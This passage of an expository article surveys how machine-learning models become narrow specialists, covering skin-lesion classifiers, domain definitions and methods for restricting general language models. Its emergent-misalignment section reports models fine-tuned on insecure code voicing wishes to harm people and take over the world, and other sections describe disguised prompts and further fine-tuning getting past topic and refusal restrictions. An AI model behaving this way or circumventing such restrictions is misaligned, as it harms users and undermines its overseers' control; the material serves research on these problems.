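# Deliberate and accidental specialisation in machine-learning models

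## What makes a model a specialist, by design or by accident

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some models handle a wide range of subjects, while others do only narrow work, such as forecasting the weather, predicting how a protein folds, or sorting photographs of moles into harmless and suspect. Builders often choose a narrow domain because the resulting model can be cheaper to run or easier to check than a broad one. But a model can also turn out narrow unintentionally, because its builders collected data from one kind of place or person, or because their training and testing did not determine which of many equally good models they would get. A *deliberate specialist* is a model whose builders chose and declared its narrow domain. An *accidental specialist* is a model that works on less than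 its builders intended, without anyone having chosen this limit.

### Training and testing

Suppose a team wants a program that takes a photograph *x* and returns a label *y*. The team gathers photographs with correct labels from a source such as a hospital archive. Statisticians treat these pairs as a sample from a distribution *P*, which describes how often each kind of photograph occurs with each label at that source. A training algorithm then changes the program's adjustable numbers, called parameters, step by step until the program's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The program with its final parameters is the model, *f*.

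Agreement on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them. So the team sets aside some of the pairs at random before training and scores the finished model on those, which is called a *held-out test*. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) used the usual method for a skin-cancer classifier, mixing images from several sources, training on a random 80 per cent and testing on the other 20.

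The held-out score estimates only how often *f* will be right on new examples from *P*. If the model is used on patients from a different distribution *Q*, its accuracy may be higher or lower. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a *distribution shift*.

The score is also an average. If *P* is a mixture of groups, the overall accuracy is the sum of *w* × *a* over all the groups, where *w* is a group's share of the data and *a* is the model's accuracy on that group. A model can therefore do very badly on a tiny group with little effect on its overall accuracy.

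Many current models go through more than one round of training. In *pretraining*, builders train a model on a large, broad body of data; a language model usually learns to predict the next fragment of text. In *fine-tuning*, they continue training it on a smaller set suited to its intended task. For the skin-cancer model in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) started with ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on the general photograph collection ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on a pool of 35,346 images of skin growths. Each round has its own data, so a model can become narrow in either.

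### Intended domain and effective domain

A model's *intended domain* is the set of inputs and tasks for which its builders declare it fit. Its *effective domain*, which only measurement can establish, is the set on which it actually performs to the required standard.

The EU AI Act has a concept similar to the first idea, a system's "intended purpose". Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same article defines performance as the ability to achieve that purpose. A high held-out score is therefore evidence of performance in the legal sense only to the extent that the held-out data resemble the declared use.

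The two domains can be compared by dividing the possible inputs and tasks into cells, such as "photographs of moles on light skin" or "chest X-rays", and setting a required score *t*. The effective domain *E* is the set of cells on which the model scores at least *t*, and the intended domain *I* is the set of cells the declaration covers. A cell outside both lies beyond a deliberate limit if the builders chose to leave it out. A cell in *I* but not in *E* is a shortfall, which is an accidental limit if nobody chose it. Cells may also be in *E* but not in *I*, where the model has an ability that its builders do not offer.

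Because both kinds of limit depend on a declaration, builders can turn one into the other without changing the model's parameters. If they discover that the model fails on some group of patients and rewrite the instructions to exclude that group, the gap between *I* and *E* closes. The change doesn't help those patients, but it does let users know that the model isn't meant for them.

### Three questions to ask of a narrow model

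Telling deliberate specialisation from accidental specialisation means asking whether anyone chose the limit, whether the model's effective domain matches the intended one, and whether users know about the limit or some mechanism enforces it. An invented case shows why all three questions are needed.

A hospital team builds a classifier that takes a photograph of a skin lesion and returns "malignant" or "benign". The declared domain is photographs of skin lesions in adults, and the team requires 85 per cent accuracy. In the archive, 97 per cent of the photographs show light skin. The model is right 95 per cent of the time on light skin and 60 per cent of the time on dark skin. Its held-out score is 0.97 × 95 + 0.03 × 60, or about 94 per cent, which is well above the requirement, so the team releases it.

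The classifier cannot read X-rays because the team decided not to build it for them, so X-rays are outside both its intended and effective domains. It also fails on dark skin, which nobody chose. The declaration covers adults of every skin tone, so this failure makes the effective domain smaller than the intended one. At another clinic, where half the patients have dark skin, overall accuracy would drop to 77.5 per cent.

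The question about users is independent of the other two. Everyone at the hospital probably knows that a mole classifier is no use for a broken hip. Yet a program with only two possible outputs will return one of them for any image, including a hip X-ray, unless the team adds a check that rejects unsuitable inputs. So a deliberate limit can be well known and still unenforced. The limit on dark skin is neither known nor enforced, and the 94 per cent figure gives users a reason to trust the model in those cases when they should not.

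A restriction can be enforced in two ways. The classifier in the example has a *capability restriction* because it never learned to read X-rays. If the team had instead put a filter in front of a general image model that can read X-rays, that model would have a *behavioural restriction*, meaning that it keeps the ability but something prevents its use.

The same model has both limits, so "deliberate" and "accidental" describe particular limits better than they describe whole models. It makes sense to call this classifier a deliberate specialist in skin lesions and an accidental specialist in light skin.

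### The same example with real classifiers

Daneshjou and colleagues tested three classifiers on the Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 440 photographs from Stanford clinics, each with a diagnosis from pathology. They graded skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest), and collected nearly equal numbers of photographs from the two ends of the scale. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

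| Classifier | Own earlier test | Diverse images, all | Types I–II | Types V–VI | All types, common diseases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

All three classifiers did worse on dark skin. DeepDerm detected 69 per cent of the malignant lesions on light skin and 23 per cent on dark. But these results are less clear-cut than the invented case. Each classifier's performance fell more between its own test and the new images of light skin than it did between light and dark skin in the new images, so skin tone cannot explain the whole drop. Scores rose when the researchers left out uncommon diseases. Doctors also seldom biopsy obviously harmless lesions, so the collection has a disproportionate share of hard cases.

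Kunwor and colleagues tried to separate the effects of skin tone and disease. They froze several networks, including their cancer-trained one, and fitted the same simple classifier on top of each to learn the new labels. On the familiar cancer images, the cancer-trained network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.62. On a collection of mostly rashes, infections and other conditions absent from its training, it reached 0.21 across seven categories, where guessing would give about 0.14. With diagnosis held roughly fixed, the gaps between skin tones were 0.10 to 0.18 and had no consistent direction; the cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest group.

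This weakens but doesn't rule out the assumption that skin tone is the main problem with such models. Each skin-tone test group had only 55 to 77 images. Kunwor and colleagues also fitted their top classifiers on the diverse images, whereas Daneshjou and colleagues tested finished products as a clinic would receive them. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined six studies and still found a gap, with an AUC of 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. AUC also differed by setting, from 0.90 in specialist clinics to 0.81 on smartphones. Few studies report failures separately by skin type, which, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from pigment, the mix of lesions, the body site or the camera.

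Whether the failure on rashes counts as accidental depends on what the makers declare the tool is for. If they offer it to a village clinic as a general skin checker, the failure is a large accidental limit. It isn't accidental if they offer the tool only for suspected cancers, because eczema is then as far outside the intended domain as a hip X-ray.

A general model can also have an accidental limit. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* lists a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o, a general model, on 324 biopsy-confirmed skin images. The model was significantly less accurate on melanoma for skin types III–VI than for lighter skin.

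### How narrow is narrow?

So far "narrow" has had no measure, and without one any model can look narrow or broad. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) propose counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, roughly the functions in its programming interface. A system is general if that number is large, regardless of how it works inside. A recommender with trillions of parameters is still a specialist if users can request only recommendations. They admit that the count is not fully rigorous, because some functions are broader than others.

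The number of tasks a model performs depends on how finely one divides them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social network. Its use could correctly be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token", and the choice affects how general the system looks. They trace the difficulty to the study of human work, where nobody has found a natural size for a task either.

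Whether anyone notices an accidental limit depends on the grain, or how finely the task is divided for testing. If the invented skin classifier is treated as performing one task, "sort lesions", it passes at 94 per cent and its effective domain equals its intended one. Dividing the task by skin tone reveals a gap in the effective domain. Dividing it further by camera, body site and disease may reveal other gaps, or groups with too few images to judge. No list of groups is complete, so a claim that the two domains match always means that they match at some stated grain.

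Other tests of generality avoid counting tasks, but they have drawbacks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft regarded a system as general if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. By that standard, they point out, Google's advertising algorithms would probably rank as more general than any language model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model must be able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Act doesn't say how many. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two signs that are only indicative: training that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model above the threshold still doesn't qualify if it does only a narrow job such as transcribing speech or sharpening images.

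*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the leading definitions of artificial general intelligence and finds no consensus. The definitions differ on scope (anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do) and on whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. Effective domain, as defined above, concerns what a model can do now. A model might score badly on a new skin disease today but well after ten labelled examples, and one would want to know that before calling it narrow.

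A weak model is bad at everything to a similar degree, but it is easy to mistake for a narrow one. A statistical test from the theory of exams helps tell them apart. It gives each model one ability score θ and each question one difficulty *d*, and sets the chance of a correct answer to σ(θ − *d*), where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If this formula fits the results, the models differ only in overall strength. If some are specialists, the formula needs an extra term that links each model's strengths and weaknesses to the features of the question. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that the simple formula fits well for a set of current cheap and expensive language models, and that specialisation mattered more in an older and more mixed set.

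### The "monotropic" proposal

Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, offer a vocabulary for deliberate specialists. They borrow it from a theory of autism, in which monotropic attention concentrates on few interests and polytropic attention spreads over many. General language models are polytropic in their scheme. A language model is monotropic if it meets four conditions:

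- Its builders deliberately restricted its training, wholly or mostly, to one well-defined domain.
- They optimised it for that domain and accepted poor performance elsewhere.
- Its training data come from validated physical, mathematical or logical models.
- It behaves predictably inside the domain and is explicitly incompetent outside it.

A model can be restricted to one domain to varying degrees. Fine-tuning a general model on domain data alone is a weak restriction, and training from scratch on domain data is the strongest. A specialist model can be any size.

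Leitão Filho and colleagues' first condition for calling a model monotropic is that its restriction be deliberate. They distinguish monotropic models from specialists that emerge through biased data collection or an underspecified training pipeline, but say nothing more on the subject. Their scheme has no category for these accidental specialists, which fail the first condition for being monotropic and are hardly "polytropic" either.

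The condition on data also excludes many models that most people would call specialists. Leitão Filho and colleagues cite PubMedBERT, a biomedical language model, as an example of the strongest restriction, but its training text came from published research, not a validated solver. They later relax the rule to admit curated measurements and expert-verified knowledge. The scheme is best taken as one preprint's proposal, useful because it requires specialisation to be intentional and treats it as a matter of degree.

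Their test case is Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It analyses power-transmission shafts using Timoshenko beam theory, which accounts for shear when calculating how a beam bends. The team generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, split equally between deflection, stress and fatigue, with worked solutions from a numerical solver. They kept only the problems that passed several checks, trained the model from scratch and tested it on 6,000 held-out problems.

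Every answer passed the automatic checks on structure and numerical grounding. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token, was 1.08 to 1.09, close to the minimum of 1. Leitão Filho and colleagues concede that it was this low partly because boilerplate code and formatting are easy to predict. On the long fatigue problems, the model stopped correctly only 85 per cent of the time. The researchers did not compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same problems, so the results cannot show that the model did well because it was trained from scratch.

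Mini-Enedina does well on choice and less well on the other two questions. Its builders plainly chose the limit, but the model enforces it weakly. When they asked it about history, literature and general physics, it produced repetitive, incoherent text rather than declining to answer. They point out that a user would notice something was wrong, but their own fourth condition describes explicit refusal as the ideal.

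The match between the two domains is the least certain part, because the held-out problems came from the same generator as the training problems and no engineer assessed the answers. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that practising engineers may phrase a problem differently from the templates. If the model performs poorly on such phrasing, this carefully designed specialist has an accidental limit inside its chosen domain, and a test on problems from the same generator would not detect it.

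## Restricting a general model after it has been trained

Mini-Enedina was trained from random parameters on shaft problems alone. Most domain-specific models are instead general models fine-tuned for one task, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI*. A coding assistant built this way retains a lot of knowledge that its users never need, such as Roman history and home cooking.

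The builders of a general model can restrict it after training by telling it to stay on topic, training it further, or removing parts of it. The methods below are ordered roughly by how much they change the model, but a larger change doesn't always remove more ability. Continued pretraining, for example, can change every parameter without removing any ability.

### Instructions and topic filters

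The lightest restriction is a system prompt, a text that the company deploying a model places before every user's message. It might describe the model as a clinic's scheduling assistant and instruct it to decline all other requests. The prompt changes the model's behaviour but not its parameters, so the model keeps all its abilities and can still answer off-topic requests despite the instruction.

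Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how often this happens. They took 20 language models whose parameters anyone can download and used system prompts to turn each into 21 different assistants. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't answer, a fallback reply, some examples, and rules for resisting manipulation. The researchers then asked 3,351 factual exam questions that had nothing to do with the assistant's job. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once after another language model had rewritten it to look like a request within the assistant's domain. These are some of the results in English, in per cent:

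| Model (parameters) | In-domain requests accepted | Plain off-domain questions refused | Disguised off-domain questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-3 (27 billion) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |

Qwen-3 refused almost every plain exam question, so the instruction worked on requests that looked off topic. When the same questions were disguised as requests within the assistant's domain, it accepted more than 70 per cent of them. Mistral accepted far fewer disguised questions, but it also refused over a quarter of the legitimate requests. Lei and colleagues improved results somewhat by adding prompt text that referred the model back to its policy or to the user's query. The policy version helped Llama-3.3 most,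 raising its off-domain refusals by 41 per cent.

Builders can also put a separate classifier in front of the model to block irrelevant requests, or behind it to block irrelevant answers. This leaves the model unchanged, and the restriction is only as good as the classifier. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested a classifier that uses the model's internal activations instead of the text. They averaged each layer's activations as the model processed a request, and trained a small network to accept or reject the request based on those averages. It separated relevant from irrelevant requests well across several models, though it sometimes rejected relevant ones. An instruction alone did much worse. In a comparison built on mathematics and programming tasks, a model given only an instruction rejected only 28 per cent of irrelevant requests of kinds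 that the other methods had not been trained on.

### Domain certification

Testing a filter can miss disguised requests that nobody thought to try. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that covers every possible prompt.

A language model *L* gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x* with probability *L*(*y* | *x*). Given a set *F* of forbidden off-domain answers, the model is ε-domain-certified if *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε for every prompt *x* and every answer *y* in *F*. An ordinary model has no useful certificate, because some strange prompt might make almost any answer likely.

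Their method, VALID, adds a second and much smaller model, *G*, which they train only on text from the domain. *G* assigns a probability *G*(*y*) to an answer without seeing the prompt. The combined system works like this:

1. The general model *L* proposes an answer *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. The system computes log₂(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)), which is large when *L* finds the answer much more likely than *G* does.
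3. If the result is at most *k* × *N*, where *k* is a threshold set in advance, the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise *L* proposes another answer. After *T* failures the system abstains.

For the combined system *M*, this gives the bound

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*).

The limit holds because an answer *y* can be accepted only if *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). The chance of returning *y* in any one round is therefore also at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), and over up to *T* rounds it is at most *T* times that amount. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt *x*, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

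Suppose *L* gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.1. *G* might give each token 0.05 if the answer is in the domain and 0.01 if it isn't. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of *L*'s probability to *G*'s is then 1 per token for the in-domain answer and about 3.3 for the other. With *k* = 2 and *T* = 1, the system returns the first answer and rejects the second. For any prompt, the probability of returning the second answer is at most 2⁴⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

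Emde and colleagues tried this on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as *L* and a 184-million-parameter *G* that they trained from scratch on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. Without restriction, *L* scored 73.4 per cent on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions. When they also required the system to accept the correct answer under a certificate of ε = 10⁻⁵, the score dropped to 66.7 per cent. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰ it was 47.7 per cent. A tighter guarantee means a lower threshold, which rejects more good medical answers along with the bad ones.

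How small ε needs to be depends on traffic. Emde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-domain answer a year. That is near the strict end of the range they tested, where the drawbacks are greatest. Even this value may be too loose, because the certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately. The chance of getting any forbidden answer is the sum of these probabilities, which they concede they cannot compute because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. They also check the certificate only against a finite sample of off-domain answers, because nobody can list all of *F*.

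The system also requires extra computation, because someone has to train *G* and run it on every proposed answer, and *L* may have to answer up to *T* times. Because *G* doesn't receive the prompt, it can't detect when a normal answer belongs to the wrong question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant for which "Once a year" is an acceptable answer, but which might give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower.

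Despite its mathematics, domain certification is still a behavioural restriction. *L* keeps all its abilities, so anyone who obtains it without the checking step has a general model. *G* is incapable outside medicine, but its answers are too poor to use on their own.

### Fine-tuning a model to refuse

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The direct way to narrow a model is to train it on requests for the tasks it should do, paired with correct answers, and on other requests, paired with a refusal. Yunis and colleagues did this with up to 2,048 requests of each kind, always using "I cannot answer that." as the refusal. They used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

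Success depended on the variety of requests that the model learned to refuse. When the training data contained many kinds of irrelevant request, plain fine-tuning worked best of the methods tested, even on kinds that the model had never seen. With few kinds, it generalised less well, and a method called circuit breakers did better. For permitted requests, circuit-breaker training keeps the model's internal activations close to what they were before. For irrelevant requests, it pushes them until they are at right angles to their original direction, which disrupts the model's ability to produce a sensible answer. On the mathematics and programming comparison, the model rejected 96 per cent of irrelevant requests of unfamiliar kinds with circuit breakers, against 28 per cent with the instruction alone. On a comparison of classification and text-generation tasks, the figures were 79 and 42 per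 cent. The two methods also combine well if the fine-tuning comes first.

Training a model to say "I cannot answer that" teaches it when to refuse, but doesn't require it to lose the knowledge behind the answers it withholds. The restriction is therefore behavioural, even though it is stored in the parameters. Emde and colleagues point to many attacks that recover information that training had suppressed. Later fine-tuning can also undo the restriction. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite several studies in which small amounts of further training, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations, come closer to a capability restriction, but scrambled activations don't prove that the knowledge is gone.

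### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also remove abilities unintentionally. Training on a narrow dataset *D* changes the parameters to lower the average error on *D*, without accounting for errors on anything else. Since a network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, a change that improves its performance on contracts may worsen its arithmetic, and *D* contains no arithmetic examples to correct this. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

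The usual remedy is to mix some general data back into the training set, so that training again penalises errors outside the domain. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this kind of replay preserves older abilities.

Forgetting is a real loss of capability, but it is an unreliable way to make a specialist because the builders don't choose which skills are lost. Training on a new task may leave an unwanted skill intact if it shares few parameters with that task, and may remove a wanted one, such as following a user's formatting instructions. If the builders still declare the model fit for a task it can no longer do, the model has an accidental limit as well as the deliberate one they imposed.

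### Narrow data can change behaviour far outside the domain

A narrow training set also gives little control over how a model behaves on other subjects. In a 2025 study described by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. The model then expressed a desire to harm people and take over the world when asked about unrelated things. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't appear when they trained on secure code, or on the same sort of insecure code presented as teaching material. So fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it, and something about the content of the answers mattered.

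Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared versions of each model trained on insecure and secure code by giving them the openings of 240 sentences to finish. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs.

They also found that the misalignment usually came late in training. On average, a model had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task before its other behaviour got measurably worse, so stopping the training early often prevented the problem with little loss of task performance. This worked less well when they trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early enough to avoid it always meant giving up more than a tenth of the task performance. The medical result is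 harder to interpret, because advice that endangers patients overlaps with test questions about harm, so some of the effect may be the trained behaviour showing up in the test.

Reported rates of misaligned answers after narrow fine-tuning vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of unrelated prompts after narrow fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0 to 40.7 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B after training on risky financial data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the rate stayed well below 1 per cent. That study also found some effect from the supposedly harmless teaching version. Domingues and colleagues warn against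 comparing these rates directly, because the rates depend on which questions researchers ask, which model scores the answers and where researchers set the cut-off. A model that has only become less competent can also look misaligned.

The reason the effect spreads is still unsettled. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer part of an explanation in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They compared models' internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that activations for unrelated prompts had moved in much the same directions as activations for the training prompts. This fits the account of forgetting above, in which narrow data limit what a model is corrected on, but the corrections change parameters it also uses for other tasks.

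Most of the open models in the insecure-code replication showed no consistent effect, so not every narrow fine-tune is dangerous. But builders who have tested a fine-tuned model only on its new task don't know how it behaves on anything else, even if it behaved well before fine-tuning.

### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, builders resume a general model's pretraining on raw text from one domain, usually with far more data than fine-tuning uses. The purpose is to add knowledge, so any restriction of the model is a side effect.

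Doll and colleagues studied when further training on domain text helps, using German medicine as the domain. They trained eight instruction-following Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. Because training on raw text alone can erode a model's ability to hold a conversation, they then merged each adapted model with its original by interpolating between their parameters. They tested 18 checkpoints of each model on multiple-choice medical questions and had another language model compare each adapted model's written answers with those of its original.

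Preference scores for the written answers reached 90 per cent of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while scores for factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training, which helps explain the gap. If training stops at two billion tokens, a model may therefore write like a German doctor without knowing much more medicine than it did at the start. The evidence for the difference in timing is suggestive rather than firm, since only six models had usable curves on both measures and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

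Whether the training is worthwhile depends on the size of the model. Doll and colleagues compared each adapted model with an unadapted one of the next size up. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's preference score against the 14-billion-parameter model from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean that the two were level. It raised the 3-billion model's score against the 7-billion one only from 0.07 to 0.16. However, larger models need much more computation for each point of improvement. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model gained about 12 times as much preference per unit of computation as the largest.

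Continued pretraining didn't help everywhere. The largest Qwen3 model scored slightly below its original on preference, as did the smallest Qwen2.5 model on the multiple-choice questions. On a set of health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models improved. Doll and colleagues suggest that when factual precision matters most, letting a model look up trusted medical sources is likely to help more. No medical experts checked the answers in their study, and most of the test material was machine-translated.

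The adapted models also showed no catastrophic forgetting when tested on general subjects. The merging step probably contributed to this, since it pulls the parameters back towards those of the general model. So these models are medical specialists only in the sense that they have been trained to be better at medicine. Neither their behaviour nor their capabilities have been restricted, and a hospital that wants a model to stay on topic would still have to add a restriction.

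### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a skill or a body of knowledge. If it works, it creates a capability restriction. It is hard to tell whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it, because the model fails the same test in either case.

One way to test whether an ability has been removed or only suppressed is to train the model a little more and see whether the ability returns faster than it could be learned from scratch. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on two families of artificial logic puzzles. They removed as many of the neurons that mattered least for one family as they could while keeping skill at that family recoverable, then trained each network briefly. This training was too short to teach the puzzles from scratch, so any skill that returned must have survived in some form. Part of the supposedly discarded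 skill at the other family returned in many of the networks but not in others, although the networks differed only in size and in the random numbers used to start their training.

They got a cleaner result by first training the network on the puzzles they wanted to keep, with an added penalty that pushes unneeded neurons towards zero. In the network they examined most closely, they could then no longer recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they removed afterwards. This shows that real unlearning is possible in principle. But the networks were tiny and the two skills were clearly defined, whereas nobody can separate the chemistry a pharmacist needs from the chemistry a poisoner needs so clearly.

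### Distillation into a smaller model

Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model, called the student, to copy the general model, called the teacher, which stays unchanged. For each training example, the teacher produces probabilities for all the possible outputs, and the student learns to match them by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. These probabilities contain more information than a single correct label. Given a badly written 4, a teacher might assign a probability of 0.8 to 4 and most of the rest to 9, from which the student can learn that the two digits look alike.

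A student model that starts from random parameters and copies the teacher only on examples from one domain has no direct opportunity to learn the teacher's other skills. This makes distillation a more dependable way to restrict capabilities than trying to delete skills from the teacher. But a student can still pick up more than its examples seem to contain. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which misalignment passed from one model to another through distillation.

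Distillation also takes a lot of training, because the student must learn every skill from scratch with only the teacher's outputs to help. Pruning avoids this by keeping part of the original network.

### Pruning

To prune a network is to remove some of its components for good. For a builder who wants a narrow model, the natural plan is to find the components that contribute least to the chosen domain and delete those. Michaud and colleagues measured the contribution of a component, such as a neuron with all the parameters leading in and out of it, by an *ablation score*:

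*s* = | average of [*loss of the full model* − *loss with the component removed*] |

The average is over examples from the narrow domain, and the loss is the model's error on each example. A score near zero means the model does about as well on the domain without the component. They scored every component and then deleted components from the lowest score up.

Removing components one at a time is too slow for a large language model, so an estimate called an *attribution score* replaced it there. The gradient, which training already computes, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. For each parameter in a component, this rate is multiplied by the change that would bring the parameter to zero, and the sum of the results approximates the component's ablation score. One gradient calculation is enough to score every component in the network.

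They also tried to prepare networks for pruning by training them with a *group-lasso penalty*. This adds λ*R* to the usual loss, where

*R* = Σ over components of √(sum of the squares of the component's parameters).

The square root measures the overall size of the component's parameters. Shrinking a component by a fixed amount reduces the penalty by the same amount, however small the component already is. A component that does little for the domain therefore keeps shrinking until it reaches zero, while a useful one stays because removing it would raise the error by more than it would reduce the penalty. The constant λ sets how useful a component must be to stay. Because the penalty applies to whole components instead of single parameters, it reduces entire neurons to zero, and these can then be deleted.

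#### Even digits

The first realistic test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Michaud and colleagues started with a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each, which classified all ten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. They compared four ways to get a small network that would recognise only even digits: training from scratch on even digits, distillation from the large network, pruning with the group-lasso penalty, and pruning by attribution score followed by more training to recover lost accuracy.

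The experiments measured how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97 per cent accuracy. Both kinds of pruning beat distillation and training from scratch, especially among the larger networks. Aggressive pruning also consistently reached 97 per cent with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which neither alternative did. The best approach was often to cut the network down quickly, accept a large drop in accuracy, and then train what was left.

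#### Python text

They next pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, to predict Python code. Deleting neurons by attribution score quickly made its predictions worse. Training the model with the group-lasso penalty beforehand made it easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance. Deleting the neurons without this preparation, then training the pruned model on more Python, recovered the lost performance more efficiently.

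For comparison, Michaud and colleagues trained new models of various sizes on Python, either from scratch or by distillation from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For a given final size and amount of Python data, the pruned models did substantially better than both. They call this result tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings separately for each model size. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to pretrain Llama. That is fair for builders who already have a general model, as most now do, but it means the result doesn't show that training a general model and pruning it takes less compute overall than training a narrow one.

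#### Random pruning did about as well

The researchers then deleted components at random instead of choosing the least important ones. The randomly pruned models were worse at first, but they caught up with enough recovery training. In one pair of runs, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions in the channel that carries information between the model's layers. When the carefully pruned model had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

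If Llama stored its knowledge of Python in one set of neurons and everything else in another, random deletion should have destroyed much of that knowledge and targeted deletion very little. The near tie suggests that the model spreads each skill over many components, and that most components contribute to many skills. Any large enough part of the network would then be about as good a starting point as any other. The surviving parts must still hold something useful, because the pruned models had an advantage over models trained from scratch.

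Part of the result may simply reflect poor targeting of the pruning. Michaud and colleagues checked their attribution scores against true ablation scores on one batch of code. The correlation, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the dimensions of the shared channel, so choosing dimensions by score was hardly different from choosing them at random. They also acknowledge that their method is simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better. The evidence that skills are spread out is therefore stronger for neurons than for the shared channel, and it comes from one small model and one domain.

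If skills do overlap this much, deleting components damages many of them at once, so pruning cannot remove only the unwanted ones. The recovery training then repairs the skill the builders care about. How well the model retains its other skills depends on how much of them survives in the remaining components and whether training on Python also repairs them. For example, Python files contain plenty of English in their comments, so a pruned model may well keep some of its English.

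Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned MNIST networks only on even digits and the pruned Llama models only on Python, which they list among the limits of their work. Their experiments show that pruning is an efficient way to get a small model that performs well in one domain. They don't show whether the model is also narrow, with a capability restriction that would persist after a little training on another subject.

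## Building a specialist through its pretraining data

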